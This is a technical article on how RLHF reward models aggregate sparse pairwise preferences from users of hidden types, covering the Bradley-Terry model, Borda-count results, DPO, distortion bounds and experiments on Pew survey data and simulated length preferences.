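# Inferring hidden types of users from a few pairwise preferences each

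## The problem: many people, few choices each, and types nobody recorded

Developers train chatbots partly on human choices. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developer uses many thousands of these picks to fit a *reward model*, which scores responses so that the ones people preferred score higher. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring responses. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

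The people who make the choices disagree about things like how long an answer should be and whether a chatbot should refuse a risky request. A reward model gives each response a single score for everybody, so fitting it settles these disagreements, usually without anyone having decided how. Researchers have therefore tried to infer from the choices what groups of people made them. This is hard because most people make only a few choices, and nobody records which group each person belongs to.

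### From choices to scores

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929 to measure "playing strengths", and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) recount in their survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. Write r(a) for the score of response a. The model then says

P(a chosen over b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

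When the scores are equal, *a* wins half the time. It wins 73% of the time with a lead of 1, 88% with a lead of 2, and more than 99% with a lead of 5.

To fit the scores, a developer takes each recorded comparison, consisting of a prompt x, the chosen response y⁺ and the rejected response y⁻, and looks for the function r that makes the recorded choices most probable. That means maximising the log-likelihood

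Σ log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

with the sum running over all comparisons. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write the same thing with the sign reversed, as a loss to minimise. Each term is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made. It sits near zero when the winner was already far ahead, and falls to about −5 when the model had the loser ahead by 5. The formula has no place for the person: two comparisons from one user enter it exactly as two comparisons from strangers would.

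The likelihood depends on the scores only through the differences r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻), so adding 10 to every score leaves it unchanged. Analysts therefore fix the level by convention, for instance by setting one score to zero or making the scores sum to zero. A score of 3 does not mean "good", and two excellent responses can have the same gap between them as two terrible ones. Each person's scores can also be shifted separately, so comparisons can show which responses each person prefers but not whether one person is better served overall than another.

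A set of comparisons contains a table of probabilities. For each prompt and pair of responses, the table gives the chance that whoever was choosing preferred the first response to the second. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, treat this table as the basic object, whatever process produced the choices. Sometimes no set of scores can reproduce the table, and the fitting procedure then returns the closest Bradley-Terry table.

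### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a person's choice but is not an input to the reward model. Their example is a company whose chatbot helps high-school students with college admissions. The company asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from high-income families and prefer other content, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. The majority gains slightly, but the low-income students, who rely on the chatbot to find out how they could afford college, lose a great deal.

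In the formal version, 80% of the users might be high-income, and each user always picks the response they value more. The pooled votes then run 80 to 20 against the grant information, whether that information is a minor convenience to the low-income students or determines if they go to college. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model fitted to such votes ranks responses by Borda count, the average probability that people prefer a response to the alternatives.

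Hidden context can include the day of the week or plain inconsistency, as well as who the person is. In Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences, raters judged one set of comparisons for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. A reward model trained on the combined data isn't given the instruction that applied to each comparison. A method that finds two clusters in that dataset may therefore have found two sets of instructions rather than two types of people.

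### User types

The simplest way to describe a population that disagrees is to divide it into *user types*, groups whose members share a reward function. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, let each type follow its own Bradley-Terry model. If type k makes up a share w_k of the population and has the reward function r_k, the chance that a randomly drawn person picks a over b is

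P(a chosen over b) = Σ_k w_k · σ(r_k(a) − r_k(b)).

Statisticians call this a mixture model. The population's choice probability comes from applying σ to each type's reward difference and then averaging over types, and nearly every difficulty in the subject comes from the order of those two operations. Averaging the reward differences first and then applying σ gives a different number, because σ flattens at both ends. If someone already has about a 99% chance of choosing an option, a much stronger preference can raise the average reward difference a lot but can raise that person's chance only to 100%.

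Suppose the same students now make Bradley-Terry choices, where 80% of them value other content above the grant information by 1, and 20% value the grant information above other content by 10. Other content wins 0.8·σ(1) + 0.2·σ(−10), or about 58% of the votes, but the average difference in value is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2, in favour of the grant information. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) make the general point that collecting one choice each from more and more people gives an increasingly precise estimate of the average of σ(difference), which can favour the opposite option from the average difference.

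A mixture of Bradley-Terry models is also not, in general, a Bradley-Terry model, as Shirali and colleagues prove. For example, suppose half the population gives three responses the scores 2, 0 and −2, and the other half is indifferent among them. Then 69% of people pick the first response over the second, and 69% pick the second over the third. A single set of scores that matched both figures would predict that 83% pick the first over the third, but only 74% do. Such misfits are visible in pooled data, so an analyst can sometimes tell that a single reward function is wrong. They don't establish that types are the reason, because a population with identical tastes could also produce a misfit if its choices followed some curve other than σ.

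### How few choices each person gives

Chatbot Arena is a public website where a visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous language models and votes for the better one. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) counted 243,329 votes from 90,051 users by 21 January 2024, an average of only 2.7 each. The site had 50 models at the time, or 1,225 possible pairs, and users wrote their own prompts, so two users would rarely have compared the same models on the same prompt.

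More data did not change this much. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed the site's log from May 2023 to August 2024, which holds 1,795,852 votes from 491,867 voter identifiers, or about 3.65 each. The typical voter cast fewer. Of the 1.26 million votes between models whose versions never changed, the most active 1% of identifiers cast 22%, which leaves roughly two and a half votes for each of the others. Across the whole log, voters chose a tie in 18.7% of votes and judged both answers bad in 17.0%, so they picked a winner only about twice per identifier. The identifiers come from network addresses, so an office may be counted as one person, and one person with a phone and a laptop may be counted as two.

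Other datasets have many choices from few people. The Anthropic preference data in Chiang and colleagues' comparison contain 338,704 conversations from 143 people, an average of more than 2,000 each. That is plenty for learning one person's taste if the data record who made each choice, but 143 people are a small sample for estimating the types in a population of users.

### Three different goals

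"Learning the types" can mean at least three things, and a method that achieves one may be useless for another.

One goal is to estimate the **distribution of types**, meaning how many there are, how large each is, and what each one values. A developer needs this to apply any standard of fairness that depends on more than the average utility. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with a response worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but under a rule that multiplies utilities, the first response is better because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. Estimating the distribution takes many people and more than one two-way choice from each, but not a long record from anyone.

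A more modest goal is to estimate the **average utility** of each response, the mean over all users of how much they value it. This is enough to choose one response for everybody, if the average is what one cares about. Anyone who knows the distribution of types can compute differences in average utility from it, but the types are not strictly necessary. Aiyer and Shao rank options by average utility without assuming that users fall into groups, by asking people to repeat comparisons. But under the Bradley-Terry model, an analyst infers how much a person cares from how consistently that person chooses, so someone who picks a over b 99 times in 100 counts for 4.6 units, and someone who picks a 73 times in 100 counts for 1. Comparisons cannot test the assumption that more consistent choosers care more.

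Personalisation has a different goal, which is to infer the **type of one given person**. A developer can learn from other people's choices which types exist and how common they are, and so make a good first guess about a newcomer. If 80% of users belong to one type, the newcomer has an 80% chance of belonging to it. More data from other users won't change that estimate, so the developer needs the newcomer's own choices to improve it.

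### Three kinds of data

- **Pooled single comparisons.** Each person makes one two-way choice, or the developer throws away the record of which choices belong together. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, write of unlabelled users who may give a single comparison that "there is no hope to cluster users", and they prove that even unlimited data of this kind do not reveal which response has the highest average utility.
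- **Linked comparisons.** Two or more choices carry the same identifier, which can be anonymous. Suppose 20% of users take the minority side on one question and 20% on another. Pooled data stop there. Linked data show whether the same 20% took the minority side both times, which suggests a type, or whether only 4% did, as one would expect if the two answers had nothing to do with each other.
- **Richer answers.** A person picks the best of three responses, or may answer "tie" or "neither", or judges the same pair twice. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue for three options in place of two, and *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about how rewards for different responses vary together.

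The Arena log is better than pooled data because its identifiers link the votes and it includes the extra buttons. But it has few repeats. Chen and colleagues found only 1,292 identifiers that had judged the same pair of unchanged models more than a month apart, and even those voters could use a new prompt each time. Within the same identifier, the share of "both are bad" votes on unchanged models rose by 1.9 percentage points a month, so the date of a vote affects what that answer means.

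### Identifiability

A quantity is *identifiable* from a certain kind of data if the distribution of those data determines it uniquely, so that unlimited data would reveal it. Chidambaram and colleagues explain that, for the distribution of types, this means any two different distributions must give different choice probabilities for at least one set of responses that people could be shown. No method can distinguish two populations whose choice probabilities are the same for every such set.

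Collecting more votes would not solve this problem, because different populations can produce the same vote share. In the student example, other content won 58% of the votes. The estimate of that figure is accurate to about half a percentage point with 10,000 votes and about a twentieth of a point with a million. But the figure would also be 58% if every student mildly preferred other content, by 0.34 in utility. Other content would then have the higher average utility, whereas in the divided population the grant information does.

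An even split is even more ambiguous. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, list three possible explanations for a 50:50 result: everyone chooses at random, two camps hold firm and opposite views, or nobody has a preference and the interface forces a choice. A developer would want to respond differently to each, but anonymous two-way votes look the same in all three cases.

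"Unlimited data" can mean more people or more questions per person. Some quantities cannot be learned from one answer per person, however many people respond, but may be learned from two. Even when a distribution of types is identifiable from linked choices, estimating it can take far more than 2.7 choices per person.

Proofs can establish what each kind of data would reveal in unlimited supply, given assumptions such as Bradley-Terry choices. Measurements on pooled data show how much the choice of aggregation rule changes actual rankings. Simulations with planted types, which the experimenter builds into artificial users, let us check a method's answer against the truth, but only for populations as tidy as the simulated ones. Tests on real people have no true types to check against, so they can show at most whether the inferred types help predict choices the method has not seen.

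## Proof that a single reward model ranks by Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove their Borda count result, Theorem 3.1, for one prompt with a finite list of responses. The theorem assumes unlimited data, an equal number of comparisons for every pair, and a reward model that can give each response any score. Under those assumptions, response *a* gets a higher score than response *b* exactly when *a* has the higher Borda count. Arun Rajkumar and Shivani Agarwal had explored similar results in 2014, though not for data with hidden context. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) treat Borda count as the voting rule implicit in this kind of training.

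### The proof

Write p(a, c) for the share of people who pick *a* over *c*, and s(a) for the score of *a*. Fitting means choosing the scores that maximise the log-likelihood. Suppose we raise s(a) slightly. Every comparison that *a* won against *c* then adds to the log-likelihood at the rate 1 − σ(s(a) − s(c)), and every comparison that *a* lost to *c* subtracts at the rate σ(s(a) − s(c)). Since *a* wins a share p(a, c) of these comparisons, the net effect is p(a, c) − σ(s(a) − s(c)). At the best fit no small change helps, so the net effects must cancel when we add them up over all of *a*'s opponents:

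Σ_{c≠a} σ(s(a) − s(c)) = Σ_{c≠a} p(a, c).

The left side is the total win rate that the model predicts for *a*, and the right side is *a*'s actual total. The fitted model matches the actual total for every response, even when its predictions for individual pairs are wrong.

Now add ½ to both sides, as if *a* had also tied with itself. The left side becomes G(s(a)), where

G(t) = Σ_c σ(t − s(c)),

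with the sum running over all the responses. G is the same function for every response, and it increases with t. A response with a larger total win rate must therefore have a higher score, and the reverse. Dividing the total by the number of responses gives the Borda count. (Leaving out the tie with itself changes the numbers but not the order.)

Developers often add a small penalty on large scores. G then gains a term proportional to t and is still increasing, so the theorem still holds. The penalty also guarantees that a best fit exists. Without it, a response that won every comparison would have no finite best score, because raising its score would always improve the fit.

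The proof uses only the win rates, so it holds whether people choose noisily or with perfect consistency, and for any number of user types. The theorem determines the order of the scores but not the gaps between them.

### An example with three responses

Suppose 60% of users rank three responses *a* > *b* > *c*, the other 40% rank them *b* > *c* > *a*, and everyone always picks the response they prefer. Response *a* wins 60% of comparisons with *b* and 60% with *c*, for a Borda count of 0.6. Response *b* wins 40% against *a* and 100% against *c*, for 0.7. Response *c* wins 40% against *a* and 0% against *b*, for 0.2. So the reward model ranks *b* first, although 60% of users prefer *a* to *b*.

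Solving the equations above gives scores of about 1.55 for *b*, 1.24 for *a* and 0 for *c*. The fitted win rates are wrong for every pair:

| Pair | Users who prefer the first | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| *a* over *b* | 60% | 42% |
| *a* over *c* | 60% | 78% |
| *b* over *c* | 100% | 82% |

The fitted win rates still add up to the right totals. For *a*, the observed rates (60 + 60) and the fitted rates (42 + 78) both sum to 120. A single set of scores could give *a* the same 60% against both opponents only if *b* and *c* had equal scores, but *b* always beats *c*. The fit therefore has some error on all three pairs, and it wrongly predicts that *a* loses to *b* more often than it wins.

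If we remove *c* from the list, *a* beats *b* by 60 to 40 and scores 0.41 higher. No user has changed their mind about *a* and *b*. Option *c* had no chance of winning, and it affected the result only because *b* beat it easily.

### When Borda count agrees with average utility

As in the student example, we can't tell from these rankings alone whether *a* or *b* has the higher average utility. That depends on how strongly each camp feels, which Borda count doesn't measure here.

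Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda count orders responses by average utility if people's deviations from the average behave like noise (their Theorem 3.2). A person's deviation is their utility for a response minus the population's average utility for that response. These deviations must have the same distribution for every response, be independent from one response to the next, and meet a mild condition on the distribution's shape, which normal and uniform noise both satisfy. A response with higher average utility is then preferred over any given alternative at least as often as a response with lower average utility is, so its Borda count is higher too.

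User types break the independence condition. If one type likes long answers, a person who values one long answer more than average probably values the next one more than average too. The theorem therefore fits a population with one shared taste and inconsistent judgments much better than a population whose tastes differ. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the two rankings can still agree when types exist.

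One might hope that they coincide at least when majorities side with average utility. Proposition 3.3 rules this out with a population of three groups:

| Share of users | Value of *a* | Value of *b* | Value of *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |

A majority prefers *a* to *b*, *a* to *c*, and *b* to *c*, and in each pair the majority prefers the response with the higher average utility. But *b* gets 90% of the vote against *c*, while *a* gets only 60% against either opponent. The Borda counts against the other two responses are 0.6 for *a* and 0.65 for *b*, so the reward model ranks *b* first even though its average utility is less than half that of *a*.

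The reason is easiest to see in Proposition 3.5, which rewrites Borda count as an average over people. Each person contributes a percentile to a response's score, which is the share of all responses they value less, counting ties as half. A student who could not afford college without the grant information and a student who finds it only slightly better than the other answers both rank it first, so they contribute the same amount.

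If a person's values for the possible responses are roughly normally distributed, moving a response from the mean to one standard deviation above it raises that person's contribution to its Borda count by 34 percentage points. Moving it from two standard deviations above the mean to three adds only 2 points. So Borda count gives little weight to differences among responses that a person strongly likes, or among those they strongly dislike.

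Siththaranjan and colleagues also fitted a reward model to an artificial population in which the responses are numbers from 0 to 1. Everyone values a response x below 0.8 at x. From 0.8 upwards, half the people value x at 2x and the other half value it at 0, so the average value is still x. But the Borda count drops from 0.9 just below x = 0.8 to 0.45 just above it. The fitted scores closely followed the Borda count and departed from the average.

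### The incentive to misreport

Voting theorists have long known that Borda count can reward people who lie about their preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters of chatbot responses face the same incentive. In the three-response example, the users who rank *a* > *b* > *c* are unhappy that *b* wins. They can't help *a* by voting for it more often, since they already choose it every time, but they can vote for *c* over *b* even though they prefer *b*. Each such vote lowers *b*'s Borda count, and if a little over a third of these users do this, *a* wins.

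The other camp can also misreport its preferences. Suppose the whole majority camp reports a > c > b. The 40% who rank *a* last can respond by reporting c > b > a, which raises *c* to a Borda count of 0.7, against 0.6 for *a* and 0.2 for *b*. Then *c* wins, although every user actually prefers *b* to *c*.

To do this well, raters would need a fair idea of what other people choose, and one rater among thousands has little influence. An organised group, or a contractor who supplies many of the raters, would be better placed to do it. The false votes would also be hard to spot, because they concern pairs that don't include the response the group wants to promote.

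### Training without a reward model

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model first. It might seem to escape the theorem, but it doesn't. Ordinary RLHF looks for a model that earns high reward while staying close to the model it started from. If π_ref(y) is the starting model's probability of writing response y, and λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away, the ideal trained model is

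π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/λ).

Rearranging gives r(y) = λ·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a constant. DPO substitutes this expression for the reward in the Bradley-Terry log-likelihood and adjusts π directly. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) orders responses by Borda count. Gölz and colleagues get the same result by noting that the substitution turns DPO's objective into the reward model's. The Borda winner is therefore the response whose probability rises by the largest factor, and it can still be rare after training if it was very rare under π_ref.

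Shirali and colleagues illustrate the consequences with three equally common types of user and three lengths of summary:

| Type | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Types A and B have strong, opposite preferences about summary length, and type C slightly prefers the medium length. The medium summary has the lowest average utility. But two of the three types prefer medium to short, and two prefer medium to long, so DPO ranks it first. They call this "mediocrity promotion".

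The margin in their example is thin. With Bradley-Terry choices, the medium summary wins 50.3% of its comparisons and each of the others wins 49.8%. Even with 10,000 comparisons per summary, the sampling error would be as large as that gap. If we double all the rewards, so that everyone chooses more consistently, the figures become 59% and 46%, and a developer would easily see the effect. But if we strengthen only the strong preferences, so that types A and B value their favourite at 10 instead of 4, the medium summary loses. So how often Borda count favours the compromise depends on the details of the population.

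### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz and colleagues measure the possible damage with *distortion*, which is the highest average utility that any response could achieve divided by the average utility of the response that a method picks, in the worst case over all populations. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that a person chooses x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where β describes how reliably people choose. If someone picks a response with utility 0 over one with utility 1 in 1% of comparisons, β is about 4.6.

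For Borda count they prove an upper limit of (L/ℓ)², where L = ¼ is the slope of σ at zero and ℓ = (σ(β) − ½)/β is the slope of the straight line from the middle of the curve to its height at β. The ratio L/ℓ measures how far σ bends away from a straight line, and it grows like β/2. The proof needs only a few steps. Write U for average utility. Because σ lies between lines with slopes L and ℓ, the win rate of x over y satisfies

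β(ℓ·U(x) − L·U(y)) ≤ p(x, y) − ½ ≤ β(L·U(x) − ℓ·U(y)).

Borda counts average ½ across responses, so the winner's count is at least ½. By the right-hand inequality, the average utility of its typical opponent is at most L/ℓ times its own. The response with the highest average utility has a Borda count no higher than the winner's. Applying both inequalities to these two responses adds another factor of L/ℓ, for a total of (L/ℓ)².

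They also construct populations in which Borda count has a distortion of about β or more when β is large. By their formulas, the worst-case distortion at β = 4.6 is between 3.1 and 5.5. A reward model could therefore rank first a response with less than a third of the highest average utility available, but never one with less than about 18% of it. The distortion is bounded only because people's choices are partly random. If everyone always picked the response they preferred, Borda count's distortion would be infinite.

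Part of the loss is unavoidable. Suppose 2.3% of users value one special response at 1 and every other response at 0, while the rest value the special response at 0 and every other response at 0.01. At β = 4.6, users then split 50:50 on every pair, even though the special response has 2.3 times the average utility of any other. With one comparison per user, a method can find the special response only by luck, so no method can guarantee a distortion below L/ℓ when there are many responses.

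*Nash learning from human feedback*, a method that looks for a way of responding that no other beats on average, attains this limit exactly. At β = 4.6, a developer could therefore guarantee 2.3 from pooled choices, whereas Borda count cannot guarantee better than 3.1.

RLHF does worse once training has to keep the chatbot close to the model it started from. Gölz and colleagues give an example with three responses, where raters see *c* so much more often than *a* or *b* that almost all the comparisons involving *a* or *b* are against *c*. Nearly everyone values *c* at 1, *a* at 1/β and *b* at 0, but a tiny minority values only *b*. The majority nearly always picks *c*, so the minority's votes give *b* a slightly better record than *a*, and therefore a higher score.

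This matters only if the chatbot cannot learn to write *c*. Suppose the starting model almost never writes *c* and the penalty prevents a large change. Training then moves the chatbot towards *b*, which hardly anyone wants, and the loss grows exponentially with β.

That example depends on raters mostly seeing responses that the starting model rarely produces. It is not known whether an exponential loss can occur when the rated responses come from the starting model itself. All of these are worst cases, found by searching for the least favourable population, so we can infer little from them about a typical one.

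### Uneven sampling and restricted models

Real datasets don't contain every pair equally often. The theorem adapts easily if the developer draws the two responses in each pair independently, even when some responses come up more often than others. The scores then follow a weighted Borda count, in which each opponent counts in proportion to how often it appears.

When users disagree, the weights can change which response wins. In the example where 60% rank a > b > c and 40% rank b > c > a, response *b* wins only if *c* makes up more than a fifth of the responses drawn. Otherwise *a* wins. A developer could exceed that share by accident, for instance with a text generator that often produces answers like *c*.

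Shirali and colleagues give a more delicate case with two equally common types. One values three responses at 6, 1 and 4, and the other values them at 3, 9 and 4. If the first two responses come up equally often, raising the third's share from 2% to 4% moves the first ahead of the second, although the second has the higher average utility. This happens even with unlimited data.

The proof breaks down when the choice of one response in a pair affects the choice of the other. Write w(a, c) for how often the data compare *a* with *c*. The condition at the best fit becomes

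Σ_c w(a, c)·σ(s(a) − s(c)) = Σ_c w(a, c)·p(a, c).

The weights on the left now differ between responses, so no single increasing function G applies to all of them. The scores also need not follow each response's share of wins. Suppose everyone agrees that four responses deserve scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and raters mostly compare the 3 with the 2 and the 1 with the 0. The response with score 2 wins only about 27% of its comparisons, while the one with score 1 wins about 73%. The fit still puts the 2 above the 1, provided that some comparisons connect the two pairs.

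Gölz and colleagues see no obvious way to extend Borda count to such data, and they prove that RLHF's distortion on it has no upper limit, whatever the value of β. They raise this as a concern about Chatbot Arena, which fits the same kind of model to its votes and deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

Pukdee and colleagues give a more general description that doesn't need Borda count. They show that the fit minimises the average of

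p·log(p/q) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

over all pairs, where p is the true win rate, q is the model's prediction, and each pair counts in proportion to how often it appears in the data. This quantity, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when q equals p and grows as they separate. When one set of scores can't match every win rate, the fit therefore sacrifices accuracy on the rare pairs to do better on the common ones.

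If a single Bradley-Terry model matches the whole table, every term can be zero at once and the weights no longer matter. A developer with plenty of data and a flexible model can check for this by reweighting the pairs. If the ranking changes, that is a sign that no single set of scores describes the population.

However, a good fit isn't evidence that people agree. Pukdee and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry model fits exactly whenever the winning and losing responses to a prompt come from two independent sources. This can happen when a developer uses one text generator for "good" responses and another for "bad" ones. A response's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of how often the good source produces it to how often the bad source does, which need not depend on users' tastes.

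The theorem's other assumption, that the model can give each response any score, also fails in practice. Suppose the reward model for the three summaries can only add or subtract a fixed amount per unit of length. The short and long summaries do equally well, so the best such model gives length no weight and scores all three the same. The medium summary still has the highest Borda count, but this model cannot score it above both of the others.

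Pukdee and colleagues' result covers restricted models, for which the fit is the closest one the restriction allows. A real reward model is a neural network trained on many prompts, often with only two responses to each. Its ranking of other possible responses depends on what it has learned from similar prompts, which Gölz and colleagues leave out of their analysis. So for a real reward model, the Borda theorem is an approximation of unknown quality. The fit still depends on people's choices only through win rates, so a strong preference and a weak but certain one affect it in the same way.

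### Is Borda count a bad rule?

There is a reasonable case for ranking by Borda count. In the example with 60% and 40% camps, *b* is everybody's first or second choice, while *a* is the last choice of 40% of users. A developer who has to give everyone the same response might well prefer *b*. With equally sampled pairs, Borda count never ranks a response first if it would lose a majority vote against each of the others, because such a response has a Borda count below ½ and some response always has at least ½.

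Ignoring how strongly people feel also has advantages. Each person's contributions to the Borda count average exactly ½ across the responses, so nobody gets more total influence by feeling more strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous". A developer who uses Borda count also doesn't need to make the untestable assumption that people who choose more consistently care more.

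The incentive to misreport is a weak argument against Borda count in particular. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which An and Du discuss, shows that every deterministic voting rule that can elect any of three or more options gives some voter a reason to lie in some situation, unless one voter always decides the outcome.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda count is the only scoring rule that one can compute from pooled win rates. A scoring rule gives each response points according to its place in each person's ranking, as when only first places count. Suppose one group has two voters, who rank the responses b > a > c and c > a > b, and another group has two voters, who rank them a > b > c and c > b > a. Every pair of responses splits evenly in both groups, but *a* has no first places in the first group and one in the second. A method that uses only the win rates therefore can't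 count first places.

The more serious objection is that the result depends on which other responses the raters saw. A rule under which *b* beats *a* when *c* makes up 25% of the sampled responses, but loses to *a* when *c* makes up 15%, is hard to defend, even if *b* can be defended as a compromise. Average utility doesn't depend on the other responses, although in general no method can recover the ranking by average utility from pooled choices.

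Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest that a developer can learn the win rates first and choose the voting rule afterwards, instead of accepting the Borda count that the standard loss function produces. Copeland's rule, for example, uses only those win rates, and counts how many opponents a response beats by a majority. In the 60/40 example it would choose *a*, with or without *c* on the list.

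## How much pooling changes the result in measured data

The proofs use populations designed to make Borda count fail. Shirali and colleagues looked for the same failures in real opinions, using surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation.

### Political groups in Pew surveys

The analysis uses 1,519 questions, each with at least three possible answers, from 19 surveys. It divides respondents into types by political leaning (Republican, Democratic, or neither). The survey data include each respondent's leaning, so the types did not have to be inferred.

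Pew's respondents picked one answer from a list and never compared two answers. Shirali and colleagues therefore assumed that each group follows the Luce-Shepard model, which extends Bradley-Terry to longer lists. In this model, the chance of picking an answer is proportional to the exponential of its reward, so an answer's reward for a group is the logarithm of the share of the group that picked it, plus a constant. If 60% of Democrats pick one answer and 15% pick another, the rewards differ by log 4, or about 1.39. The researchers used these rewards to calculate how often each answer would beat each of the others, and so its Borda count.

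They then checked whether the Borda ranking would change if some answers appeared in comparisons more often than others. The ranking could change for 306 questions (20%), and the top answer could change for 136 (9%). For the other 80%, no set of frequencies changes the order, because in any pair of answers, the higher-ranked one does at least as well as the other against every opponent.

They measured the size of a shift by its *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the answers' frequencies. This is the share of appearances that has to move from some answers to others. For each question, they calculated the smallest shift from equal frequencies that would change the ranking. It was below 0.23 in half of the 306 cases.

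They call this change modest, but with four answers at 25% each, a shift of 0.23 could mean almost removing one answer and nearly doubling another. It is also the smallest shift that changes the ranking, measured in the most effective direction, so many other shifts of that size would leave the ranking unchanged. But the frequencies in a developer's own data could easily be further from equal than this.

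In one question, 5,101 people said how likely they were to seriously consider an electric vehicle the next time they bought a vehicle. 45% leaned Republican, 48% Democratic, and 7% leaned neither way or refused to say. With equal frequencies, Borda count ranks "not too likely" first, although it was only the second or third most common answer in each group. The average reward is highest for "not at all likely", the most common answer among Republicans and the second most common among people with no leaning. A shift of 0.2 in the frequencies changes which answer Borda count ranks first.

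Shirali and colleagues picked this question because it shows a discrepancy. They report that Borda count and average reward rank the answers the same way for most questions, but give no figure. They suggest this is because the political groups often gave very similar answers, so one reward function would have described everyone well enough. The 20% is therefore the share of questions where the sampling frequencies can matter, and we can't read it as the share where pooling gives the wrong answer.

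The analysis could also understate disagreement. If 60% of Democrats firmly hold one view and 40% firmly hold another, the method records a single Democratic type whose members waver between the two. Dividing people by age or income as well might have revealed more conflicts.

It is also unclear what the average reward of a survey answer means. A developer's response leaves users better or worse off, but nobody is given a survey answer such as "not at all likely". The surveys show how real opinions are distributed across groups, but we can learn little from them about what users would lose under a particular ranking.

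### Three simulated tastes in length

Halpern and colleagues point out that sparse data and generalising across prompts obscure the voting rule in practice. The Pew calculation leaves out both because it applies the Borda formula directly. Shirali and colleagues' other large experiment includes them, because they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, an open language model from Meta.

The experimenters took 160,800 pairs of responses from Anthropic's preference dataset, discarded the human labels, and simulated new ones. One type of user preferred long texts, one short, and one medium-length, with the prompt counted as part of the length. Since the experimenters wrote the three reward functions, they knew the true average reward of every response. They tested each trained model on 17,104 further pairs, counting how often it ranked the two responses in the same order as the true average did.

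For the pooled version, a randomly chosen type labelled each pair once. For the other version, all three types labelled each pair repeatedly until they agreed, and the experimenters kept that label. The table gives averages over five training runs.

| Training method | One label from a random type | Unanimous label from all types |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 89.6% | 93.9% |
| DPO | 67.4% | 71.7% |

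Unanimous labels help because they follow an ordinary Bradley-Terry model whose scores are three times the average reward, so the standard fitting procedure recovers the right ranking. If type k's reward difference between *a* and *b* is d_k, the odds that this type picks *a* are exp(d_k). The odds that all three types pick *a*, rather than all three picking *b*, are the product of the separate odds, exp(d_1 + d_2 + d_3), and the sum in the exponent is three times the average reward difference.

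The gain is 4.3 percentage points for both methods. It appeared in all five runs, but varied from 1.9 to 6.6 points for the reward model and from 1.0 to 8.7 for DPO. The pooled reward models ranged from 85.4% to 92.3%, so random variation between training runs mattered about as much as the labels did. Choosing a reward model over DPO made a difference of 22 points.

Some of the gain probably comes from more reliable labels, since three labels that agree are more reliable than one even if everybody has the same tastes. A response with a lead of 0.5 wins 62% of single votes, but when three like-minded voters agree, they choose that response 82% of the time. Shirali and colleagues didn't include a control with equally reliable labels from a single type, so we can't tell how much of the 4.3-point gain comes from removing the distortion that pooling causes.

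Collecting unanimous labels would also take many answers. Suppose one type favours the first response by 3, another favours the second by 3, and the third is indifferent. The three types then agree only once in about 22 rounds, so one usable label takes about 66 answers. A developer would also need to know everyone's type in advance. Even with unanimous labels and known types, the improvement was small, because the pooled reward model already ranked about nine pairs in ten correctly.

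### Distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed *distributional preference learning* (DPL) in 2023, which needs no information about who made each choice. It gives each response a distribution of scores instead of a single score. The distribution is meant to show how the response's value varies with the hidden context, so it should stay wide for a divisive response even with unlimited data.

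In the mean-and-variance version, the score of response *a* has a normal distribution with mean μ(a) and standard deviation s(a). The model imagines drawing one score for each response and choosing the higher. When a person picks *a* over *b*, the loss is

−log Φ( (μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²) ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations to make this loss small across all the recorded choices.

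A wide distribution pulls a response's win rates towards 50% against both strong and weak opponents. Suppose *a* has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, and its opponents have standard deviations of 0.5. It then beats an opponent with mean 0 in 69% of comparisons and one with mean 2 in 31%. If *a* also had a standard deviation of 0.5, a lower mean could still explain the 69%, but the model would then predict a win rate of only 1% against the stronger opponent. Detecting a wide spread therefore requires comparisons with several opponents of different quality.

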